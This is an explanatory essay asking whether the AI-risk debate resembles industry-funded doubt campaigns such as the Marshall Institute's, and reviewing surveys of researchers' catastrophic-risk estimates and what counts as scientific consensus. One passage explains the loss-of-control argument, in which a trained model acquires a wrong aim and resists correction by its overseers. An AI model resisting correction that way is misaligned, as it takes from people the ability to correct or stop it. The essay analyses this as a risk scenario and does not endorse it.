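# Do disputes over AI risk resemble the battles between scientific consensus and industry-backed contrarians?

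## The Marshall Institute and the pattern it stands for

The George C. Marshall Institute was a conservative think tank in the Washington area that operated from 1984 to 2015. It is best known for its campaign against the evidence that human activity is warming the climate. Distinguished physicists led the campaign, and in the institute's later years it received money from the oil industry. Writers on science policy treat the institute as the standard example of how prominent scientists can delay regulation of an industry by casting doubt on findings that most specialists accept. Both camps in the argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe now cite histories of this kind, and each compares the other to the side that was in the wrong.

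### What the institute did

Three physicists founded the Marshall Institute. Frederick Seitz had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences, Robert Jastrow had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and William Nierenberg had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Their first cause was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Nobody had yet built such a shield, and many physicists believed it could not be built. The founders were not habitual doubters. In 1987, for example, Jastrow warned in print that within five years the Soviet Union would be strong enough to dominate the world without firing a shot, but it collapsed in 1991.

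By then the institute had already turned to the environment. In 1989 it opened a climate programme and published a report arguing that cyclical changes in the sun's intensity would offset any warming from greenhouse gases. *George C. Marshall Institute (GMI)*, a profile on the anti-climate-denial website DeSmog, says the administration of George H. W. Bush used the report to argue for a more lenient climate policy, even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, refuted it. Bush still signed the UN's climate convention in 1992. In 1994 the institute published a paper in which Seitz disputed the danger that industrial chemicals called CFCs posed to the ozone layer. He also wrote that there was no good evidence that breathing secondhand tobacco smoke was truly dangerous in normal circumstances.

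The institute began taking corporate money later than is usually said. At first it accepted funds only from private foundations and individuals, to avoid conflicts of interest. It dropped that rule in the late 1990s, and its first corporate gift then came from the Exxon Education Foundation. The donations listed by DeSmog, a campaigning group, add up to $11.7 million. The list draws on tax filings and includes some figures that DeSmog has not checked. Two conservative foundations, Bradley and Sarah Scaife, gave nearly three quarters of the total, while ExxonMobil and its foundation gave about 7 percent. *George C. Marshall*, by the Climate Investigations Center, another campaigning group, puts ExxonMobil's total at $865,000 between 1997 and 2015, including $495,000 for climate programmes.

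So Exxon can hardly have bought the founders' opinions in 1989, but it did find those opinions useful before it paid for any. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe an AI tool for searching the internal papers of tobacco, oil and chemical companies. They found a September 1992 Exxon employee newsletter with an article that cites a Marshall Institute study to dismiss "dire predictions" of a warming catastrophe.

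People who worked at the institute disagreed about whether its funding influenced its work. Matthew Crawford, who became executive director in 2001 and left after five months, later wrote that the job "sometimes required me to reason backward, from desired conclusion to suitable premise." William O'Keefe, the institute's chief executive and a former chief operating officer of the American Petroleum Institute, said that no self-respecting think tank would take money to support preconceived notions.

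The institute's climate work eventually drove donors away. Vaidyanathan (2015) reported in *Think tank that cast doubt on climate change science morphs into smaller one* that the institute took in $319,092 in 2014 and spent close to $500,000. William Happer, a retired Princeton physicist who had chaired the board, told her that foundations that would normally have funded defence research stayed away because of the Marshall name, and that bad press had also ended the fossil-fuel funding. The defence work moved to another Washington think tank, and a small successor, the CO2 Coalition, continued the climate work.

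### Merchants of Doubt

The institute figures in this argument because of *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that it was part of a much longer campaign. They followed Seitz, Jastrow, Nierenberg and a fourth physicist, S. Fred Singer, through public disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. They found the same few men using the same tactics, usually far from the fields where they had made their names.

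Tobacco companies developed the method. Teagarden (2018), in a summary of *Merchants of Doubt*, recounts how the industry hired a public relations firm to challenge the evidence that smoking kills, then sought renowned scientists to help. "Doubt is our product," an executive wrote in a 1969 memo, explaining that it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Seitz knew almost nothing about smoking research, but he had led both the National Academy and Rockefeller University. From 1979 to 1985 he ran a programme for the R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company that gave $45 million to biomedical researchers, according to Eliason's extracts from *Merchants of Doubt*. The research was meant to produce evidence and expert witnesses for the company's defence in court.

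Doubt is a cheap thing to make. A company that wants to put off a rule does not have to show that its product is safe; it only has to keep the danger unproven, and since scientists almost never claim certainty, there is always some honest uncertainty to enlarge. The tobacco industry even taught this. Akselrad and Proctor describe its "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a series of sixteen conferences between 1975 and 1988 at which company staff, lawyers and friendly outsiders learned lines such as "statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship." In the acid rain dispute the doubters combined scientific uncertainty with cost, and called regulation a billion-dollar solution to a million-dollar problem. (Oreskes and Conway think the quip was wrong about acid rain.)

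Historians have disputed parts of this account, mostly those about motive and about Nierenberg. *Merchants of Doubt* holds that the physicists saw regulation as a step towards socialism. In Hamblin's *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (2011), where four historians assess the book, Neil Maher accepts that these men deliberately sowed doubt but finds too little evidence that free-market conviction was the reason. Ronald Doel would rather study them as people who ranked risks differently, an approach that fits Jastrow, who was alarmed by the Soviet Union but not by carbon dioxide. *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse* (2008), a cultural study of the three founders, proposes that they were defending their standing as an elite of physicists in a society that had begun to think differently about science.

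The quarrel over Nierenberg concerns a 1983 National Academy report on carbon dioxide. In 2008, Oreskes, Conway and a third co-author claimed that Nierenberg, who chaired the committee, altered the report's summary and conclusions to play down other scientists' concern. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) argues in reply that the whole committee stood behind the conclusions, which matched other assessments of the time. Its lead author is Nierenberg's son, but Spencer Weart, a historian of climate science who admires the book, also writes in the roundtable that Oreskes and Conway cannot prove deliberate distortion in this case.

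In their reply to the roundtable, Oreskes and Conway make a correction that popular versions of the story tend to omit. The physicists they wrote about began to play down global warming in 1983, out of conviction, and the earliest coordinated corporate campaign against carbon regulation that Oreskes and Conway could identify dates from 1989. Money later helped spread the physicists' views.

### Six features to look for

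This history shows a general pattern, called the Marshall pattern here, in which a few eminent scientists, backed by funders with a stake in the outcome, dispute a finding that specialists have settled, and so delay regulation. The scientists supply manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty that an interested party produces or exaggerates in order to delay action. Comparing the pattern with other disputes requires more detail, so its parts are set out below, each with an example from climate or tobacco.

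1. Specialists have settled a finding. When Oreskes reviewed nearly a thousand peer-reviewed climate papers in 2004, she found none that rejected human-caused warming.
2. The prominent dissenters are eminent, but in some other field. Seitz was a physicist when he lent his name to the defence of tobacco.
3. A sponsor gains from delay. R. J. Reynolds sold cigarettes for as long as the question of harm seemed open.
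4. The product is doubt and not a rival theory. In 1997 Exxon's newsletter told employees that the link between fossil fuels and warming was "only a belief, shrouded in uncertainty."
5. Press coverage treats unequal sides as equal. Reporters on global warming gave a handful of contrarians the same standing as the climate scientists they disputed.
6. Private knowledge contradicts public statements. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was harmful while they told the public that the matter was unresolved.

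Of these features, the settled finding matters most. Without it, a famous outsider with a rich sponsor has a conflict of interest in an open scientific argument, which is worth knowing but very different from what the tobacco companies did. The settled finding also determines whether balanced coverage is a fault. Balance is ordinary good practice on an unanswered question, but Oreskes and Conway complain that it became a form of bias because reporters applied it to a question that researchers had already answered.

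Private knowledge matters because it separates deception from error, but it is also the hardest of the six to observe. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced open the tobacco company files that Oreskes and Conway used, more than two decades after the "Doubt is our product" memo. Akselrad and Proctor describe a similar case at the maker of the weedkiller paraquat. In 1971, a company scientist judged a vomiting agent "not suitable" as a protection against poisoning because it would act too late. The company chose that same agent in 1976 and sold it as a safety feature. Nobody outside the company could have known of the contradiction at the time. If a young industry shows no sign of such contradictions, it may have nothing to hide, or no court may yet have made it hand over its files.

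The Marshall Institute itself does not match all six items. Its 1989 report about the sun offered a rival explanation of a sort, although its founders did not test it. Oreskes and Conway write, in a passage quoted by Pomona College Magazine (2019), that over more than twenty years these men did almost no original research on the issues they argued about. Most of the listed money came from foundations with a political outlook and no obvious product to protect. The evidence of private knowledge comes from companies, while the founders, on Oreskes and Conway's own account, were acting on their beliefs. A dispute can therefore closely resemble the standard example without matching every item, and a single match proves very little.

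### What the argument about AI is about

The AI dispute centres on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk, a narrower term, is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

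Misuse is the easiest of these to picture. A model that is highly capable in biology might help a malicious person make a pathogen, and one that can break into computers might help attack a power grid. An accident can happen without malice if a system controlling something vital fails in a way its operators do not catch.

The case for loss of control takes more steps. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting a vast number of internal settings until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The scores only reflect what someone thought to measure, so a model might acquire an aim that looks right during training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it stays switched on and has money and computing power, so a system with the wrong aim may have reason to resist correction. If it is also better than its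 overseers at planning and persuasion, it might succeed. Researchers who expect this outcome add that competition between labs leaves little time to investigate the risk.

Sceptics reject different steps in the argument. Some doubt that training gives a model stable aims of its own. Others grant that it might, but expect people to notice and fix problems while the systems are still weak, or think that intelligence alone gives much less power than the argument requires. Someone can also take misuse very seriously but dismiss loss of control, or the reverse. "AI risk" covers several claims, so an accusation of "denial" is only as clear as the claim supposedly being denied.

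### Both camps claim the precedent

In an interview with the Guardian in May 2024, Max Tegmark compared AI companies to the tobacco industry. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He said that journal articles linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but regulation took decades because the industry worked to distract people. He thought AI companies were now distracting people from the risk of extinction in the same way. In his version, the labs play the part of the industry sponsor, and people who call the danger remote provide the distraction, knowingly or not.

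The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, described financial interests on the other side of the debate in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the debate to Prohibition, when bootleggers profited from a ban on alcohol that sincere reformers had won. In his version, the bootleggers are AI executives who want regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors, and the professional researchers of AI risk are "paid to be doomers." Tegmark and Andreessen both have a stake in the outcome, and both discount what experts say because of who pays them.

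Singer made that move in 1989, when he suggested that scientists who opposed ozone-destroying chemicals were after prestige, research grants and the feeling that they might be saving the world. Weart, in Hamblin's roundtable, calls this a new tactic because scientists had never before systematically accused a whole research community in this way, even in the fights over tobacco. Singer was wrong about the ozone layer, but an accusation about money is also central to the case against Seitz, and there it was accurate. A reader therefore can't tell from the accusation alone which kind of dispute the AI one is. The other features have to be checked against each camp to see how many of the six the AI dispute has, on which side, and whether they include a settled finding.

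## What surveys of AI researchers find

Surveys of AI researchers do not show a consensus on how dangerous AI is. In January 2024, a headline reported that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure was the median answer in a large survey, but individual answers varied widely. Depending on how they put the question, surveys have made the same profession look either alarmed or barely interested.

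### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The headline came from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (journal version, October 2025), tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research. In October 2023 they wrote to all 18,459 working email addresses they had found, offering $50 for about 15 minutes' work. 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15 percent.

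Grace and colleagues asked all participants to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent who got further also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The basic version was about the probability that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", close to the usual definition of existential risk. The second version attributed the same outcome to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." The third added a 100-year time limit to the basic version. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues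 (January 2024) gives the averages and the spread for each.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is "extremely bad", assuming machines outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
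| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

People in the field call a person's answer to this sort of question their p(doom). On the basic version of the question, the mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Half the respondents answered 5 percent or less, and roughly a quarter answered 20 percent or more. A reader told that "researchers think there is a 5 percent chance" could easily mistake the middle of a wide range of answers for a shared estimate.

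In the third row of the table, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances generally, even though the second event includes the first and so must be at least as likely. Chance differences between the groups may explain some of this, and naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. But the groups' answers differed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the share who said 10 percent or more was 47 percent for the broader question and 51 percent for the narrower one, just enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent. A similarly small shift in answers could change the headline figure of 5 percent.

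Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The median estimate for such an outcome was 5 percent in 2023, as it was in 2016 and 2022, so the 2023 result doesn't simply reflect the excitement after ChatGPT's release.

### Who answered, and who did not

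Some researchers AI Impacts approached thought its survey was slanted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to answer them. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would become better than humans at everything, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

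Dietterich is right about the assumption in the long-run question, but the three direct questions don't contain it, and their mean answers were higher. Van Erven's complaint also fits poorly with the results, since the one version that named a cause, loss of control, got the highest answers.

Dietterich's second objection is harder to answer. He doubted that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. AI Impacts largely concedes this in the *FAQ* on its methods, where it describes the forecasts as rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable. It argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That seems fair, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one in the headlines.

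Eighty-five percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not reply. Among those who did, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If every nonrespondent would have given a lower chance, that share would fall to about 9 percent of everyone contacted. That assumption is unrealistic, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the nonrespondents resemble the people who answered.

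AI Impacts has several reasons to think that they do, at least roughly:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have left in annoyance at the extinction questions.
- Only 10 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many committed campaigners there can have been.
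- Respondents who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little" gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment, 5 percent.

The last of these is the most persuasive, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire to promote a view of it. But it can't rule out the opposite bias, in which researchers who find the subject silly delete the email. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

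Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she tends not to do extra work for strangers, and guessed that busy senior people would be missing from the results. Grace and colleagues found that she was partly right: authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person on the list. This made little difference to the result, because 59 percent of the highly cited authors gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Experience mattered somewhat more, as the share was 48 percent among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

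Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose attendees work on harms such as discrimination. Analyzing the response rate cannot correct for this omission, and the survey has no separate sample of these researchers.

Critics have also noted that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the research. AI Impacts replies that a large part of the money raised for the survey went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it has been easy to find funding for this kind of work without pleasing anyone. Neither point rules out a subtler influence on which questions get asked. A funder with other interests might have paid for a large survey about discrimination or jobs, which might have led to different headlines.

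### Percentages and odds

The most serious doubt about these numbers comes from a test on people outside the field. As Grace and colleagues report, Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were hundreds of thousands of times lower when the question was asked one way rather than another. According to AI Impacts, the people who gave the lower estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

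The test changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more. Both could have had an effect. Someone filling in a box marked "percent" will probably think in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. Someone who has just read about lightning has an example of a rare event to compare with, and may also think the questioner has a rare event in mind. It isn't obvious that either answer is the person's real opinion.

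AI Impacts doubts that the effect explains its results. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to give a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave figures far above 5 percent, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express a tiny probability. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably come across other rare risks to compare it with, gave a median of 9 percent, against 5 percent for those who had thought little about it, though they may have thought about it a lot because they were already worried. These arguments are reasonable, but they are no substitute for repeating the "1 in X" test on AI researchers.

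Wording also affects researchers' answers, though the direct evidence concerns dates, not danger. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked another group the same question about every *occupation*, and the date moved to 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The form of the question mattered too. People who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent expected the task milestone in 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

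Grace and colleagues summarise other surveys of researchers, in which the questions were worded differently. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, about 20 percent of those they had contacted. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was "plausible" that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36 percent agreed. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72 percent were optimistic.

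One person could hold all of these views without contradiction. A professor might be optimistic about AI overall, think a nuclear-scale disaster is plausible, and put the chance of the worst outcome at 2 percent.

### What worries researchers most

An international survey published in 2025 by a team at University College London contrasts most sharply with the AI Impacts survey. It covered more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers by hand and found that 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1).

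Karanam answers her title's question with "Our survey suggests not", which is somewhat stronger than the data support. No topic reached 11 percent, so low shares were normal, including for privacy and bias. The 3.4 percent also depends on how the coders divided the categories, since they counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately. Together the four come to about 10 percent at most, because one answer could fall under several categories. That would put them level with malicious use, although some of those answers were not about catastrophe.

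The larger difference is between asking for a probability and asking for a top worry. Suppose a hundred researchers each believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction and is certain to flood politics with fabricated video. Asked for the probability of extinction, all hundred would say 5 percent. Asked what worries them most, all hundred might say fabricated video, because it is already happening and they may feel able to do something about it. The same beliefs would produce a median of 5 percent in the first survey and no mention of extinction in the second, and both results would be accurate.

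Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were more often concerned about human misuse of AI than about machines out of control. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses was also among the top five concerns, at 73 percent, so respondents' worries did include mass death. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals was not in the top five.

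The UCL survey also has weaknesses. According to AI Impacts, which has a rival survey to defend, the UCL survey had a response rate of 4 percent, and the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The survey does measure well what comes to researchers' minds without prompting, which for most of them is not extinction. It may be a better guide than any median probability to what the profession would like governments to work on first.

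### Asking people who study the risks

Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey had never studied the dangers of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked people who had. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 people they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a policy think tank, or at least three research contributions on AI risk and governance.

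The experts looked at 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk in their own area, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. If governments and companies continued as they were, the experts on average put the chance of the highest level, "catastrophic", at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, ranked highest, at 21.5 percent. In a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

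These figures are less startling given how broadly Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe. A harm counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. A series of frauds that killed nobody could qualify, which explains how false information can have a 12.8 percent chance of causing catastrophe within five years. The percentages for the 18 risks are therefore not estimates of the chance of mass death. They also can't be added up, because one disaster might count under several risks. The averages are means, which a few very worried experts can pull upward.

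The sample also leans towards worry. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people whom they could track, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. Other respondents came through routes that included a public self-nomination form. People who study AI risk for a living and volunteer to rate it probably already believe the risks are real. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that having experts rate only their own specialities may have raised the figures further.

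An extreme case gives some idea of how strong self-selection can be. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard book talk a near-copy of the basic AI Impacts question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. Some of the gap may come from an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and some from the two and a half years of AI progress between the surveys. Much of it surely comes from the kind of people who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title.

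Every expert panel is less lopsided than that audience. But AI risk specialists chose their subject, and a survey of them can't show how much their views reflect what they have learned about the danger and how much they reflect what led them to study it.

### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has assembled a more mixed group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes planned monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting competitions. The general public is surveyed for comparison. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter were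 computer scientists, so "experts" here means a different group from the authors AI Impacts surveyed.

In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophe, defined as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

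| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

People may therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is partly because they disagree about how fast it is improving. Two panellists could accept every number in this table and still give estimates of the risk this century that differ fivefold, because one expects the scenario in the left-hand column and the other expects the one in the right-hand column.

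The first wave of the institute's survey did not directly ask experts how likely they think rapid progress is. It described three possible states of AI in 2030 and asked panellists to predict how many of their fellow panellists would eventually pick each as the closest match. Bouchard (2025), in a forum post about what she called a major flaw in the survey, objected to making people choose among three fixed descriptions. Another complaint was that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities, which the question had not asked for. The institute then changed its wording, according to the discussion beneath *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In the revised report, the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to judge the rapid description the closest match, which is not the same as a 23 percent chance that it comes true.

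One of the panel's short-range forecasts has already been tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. AI had nearly reached the median forecast with almost eight months of the year left. One forecast is weak evidence, but it is a reason to pay attention to the right-hand column.

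The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Superforecasters were slightly above the experts on this question, but they have sometimes been much more sceptical than specialists about the worst outcomes. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, their median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, against 3 percent for the AI experts.

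### Where researchers agree

The surveys differ in what they asked about as much as in whom they asked, and the table below lists the main ones together.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Medians of 5% to 10% |
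| Karanam, published 2025 | 3,718 AI researchers | 4% | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues, September to November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | 20% of tracked invitations | Chance of a catastrophe by 2030 (over a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or equivalent) | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | Standing panel of mixed experts | Recruited panel | Chance that AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median of 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

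An average of these results would not be meaningful, because each question covers a different event. The AI Impacts question includes a future in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses the power to decide anything. The forecasting panel's question excludes that future but includes a disaster that kills a billion people, even if the survivors recover.

Serious AI researchers do not all dismiss the danger, and majorities of those surveyed agree on some points. In the 2023 survey, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety. Grace and colleagues also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. At least 64 percent gave some probability, however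 small, to an extremely bad outcome.

Respondents agreed less on other questions. Most did not think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower pace than the current one and 38 percent chose a faster one. More than half also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of those who wanted more safety research must therefore also have thought that much of the public's concern came from misunderstanding.

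Grace and colleagues conclude from the spread of answers that no strong evidence, understood by all experts, makes a catastrophic outcome either certain or implausible. In the 2023 survey, 42 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, and about one in ten put it at 25 percent or more. Neither group is a handful of holdouts against an otherwise united profession, which bears directly on any comparison with the Marshall Institute.

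All of these surveys also count opinions about the future, whereas Oreskes's 2004 review of the climate literature counted published research on warming that scientists had already measured. Researchers can disagree in their forecasts and still have established narrower findings about existing systems, but a survey of their probability estimates would not detect those findings.

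## Whether any claim about AI risk is settled

Researchers have established some worrying facts about today's AI models but have not settled whether those facts lead to catastrophe. Climate science is the obvious standard for a settled claim, but its central finding is narrower than it sounds.

### What climate scientists agree on

The climate consensus concerns the cause of warming that has already happened. Thermometer records show that the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century, and scientists agree that people caused most of the recent warming, mainly by burning fossil fuels. Several independent lines of evidence support this. The carbon in coal and oil has a different mix of isotopes from the carbon in the air, and the air has been shifting towards the fossil mix. Satellites have recorded less heat escaping to space at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs. The stratosphere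 has cooled while the air beneath it has warmed, whereas a brighter sun should have warmed both.

Partly for political reasons, researchers have tried to measure how much scientists agree on the cause of global warming. One advocate of this work explained in Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* that people who think scientists disagree about the cause see no reason to act until the scientists have worked it out.

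The best-known count comes from Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011 by whether they endorsed or rejected the view that humans are causing global warming. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1 percent endorsed it. The famous "97 percent" comes from this figure, which excludes the two thirds of abstracts that took no position. Cook and colleagues also invited authors to rate their own papers. Only 35.5 percent of those papers were rated as taking no position, and 97.2 percent of the rest as endorsing the human cause.

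In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), a critic objected that Cook and colleagues had not tested for systematic differences between raters or explained how they kept the raters independent. The critic thought that clearing up these points would establish the study as the best estimate of the consensus.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for newer work. Their search returned 88,125 papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random and rated the abstracts with the authors' names and the journals hidden. After removing 282 that were not climate science, they found that four of the remaining 2,718 disputed that humans cause climate change, so 99.85 percent did not. To find more dissent, they used a program that picked out words unusually common in sceptical papers,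 such as "cosmic" and "rays", and ranked the whole collection by them. They read the top 1,000 abstracts and found 28 sceptical ones.

The 99.85 percent figure counts abstracts that took no position as agreeing, and these made up more than two thirds of the 2,718. Lynas and colleagues defend this by pointing out that few geologists restate their belief in plate tectonics. They also think it very unlikely that researchers who doubted the human cause would repeatedly publish on the effects of climate change without ever raising the question. Without the papers that took no position, agreement is still 99.53 percent, so how they are counted hardly matters for climate.

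Most papers on machine learning do not mention human extinction. Counting their silence as agreement would therefore support both the conclusion that almost every researcher thinks AI will kill everyone and the conclusion that almost every researcher thinks it won't. Silence means agreement only where a field already takes the claim for granted, and a count of papers can't establish that by itself.

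### When agreement is evidence

Experts can agree and still be wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1984 one of the few who blamed bacteria infected himself with them to make his case, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The philosopher Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) discusses this case and argues that outsiders who can't check a consensus for themselves should trust it when knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement.

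Experts can also reach a consensus through luck, a shared bias or a decision to hide their disagreements. American geneticists hid theirs in 1956, when they published a joint report on atomic radiation despite major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

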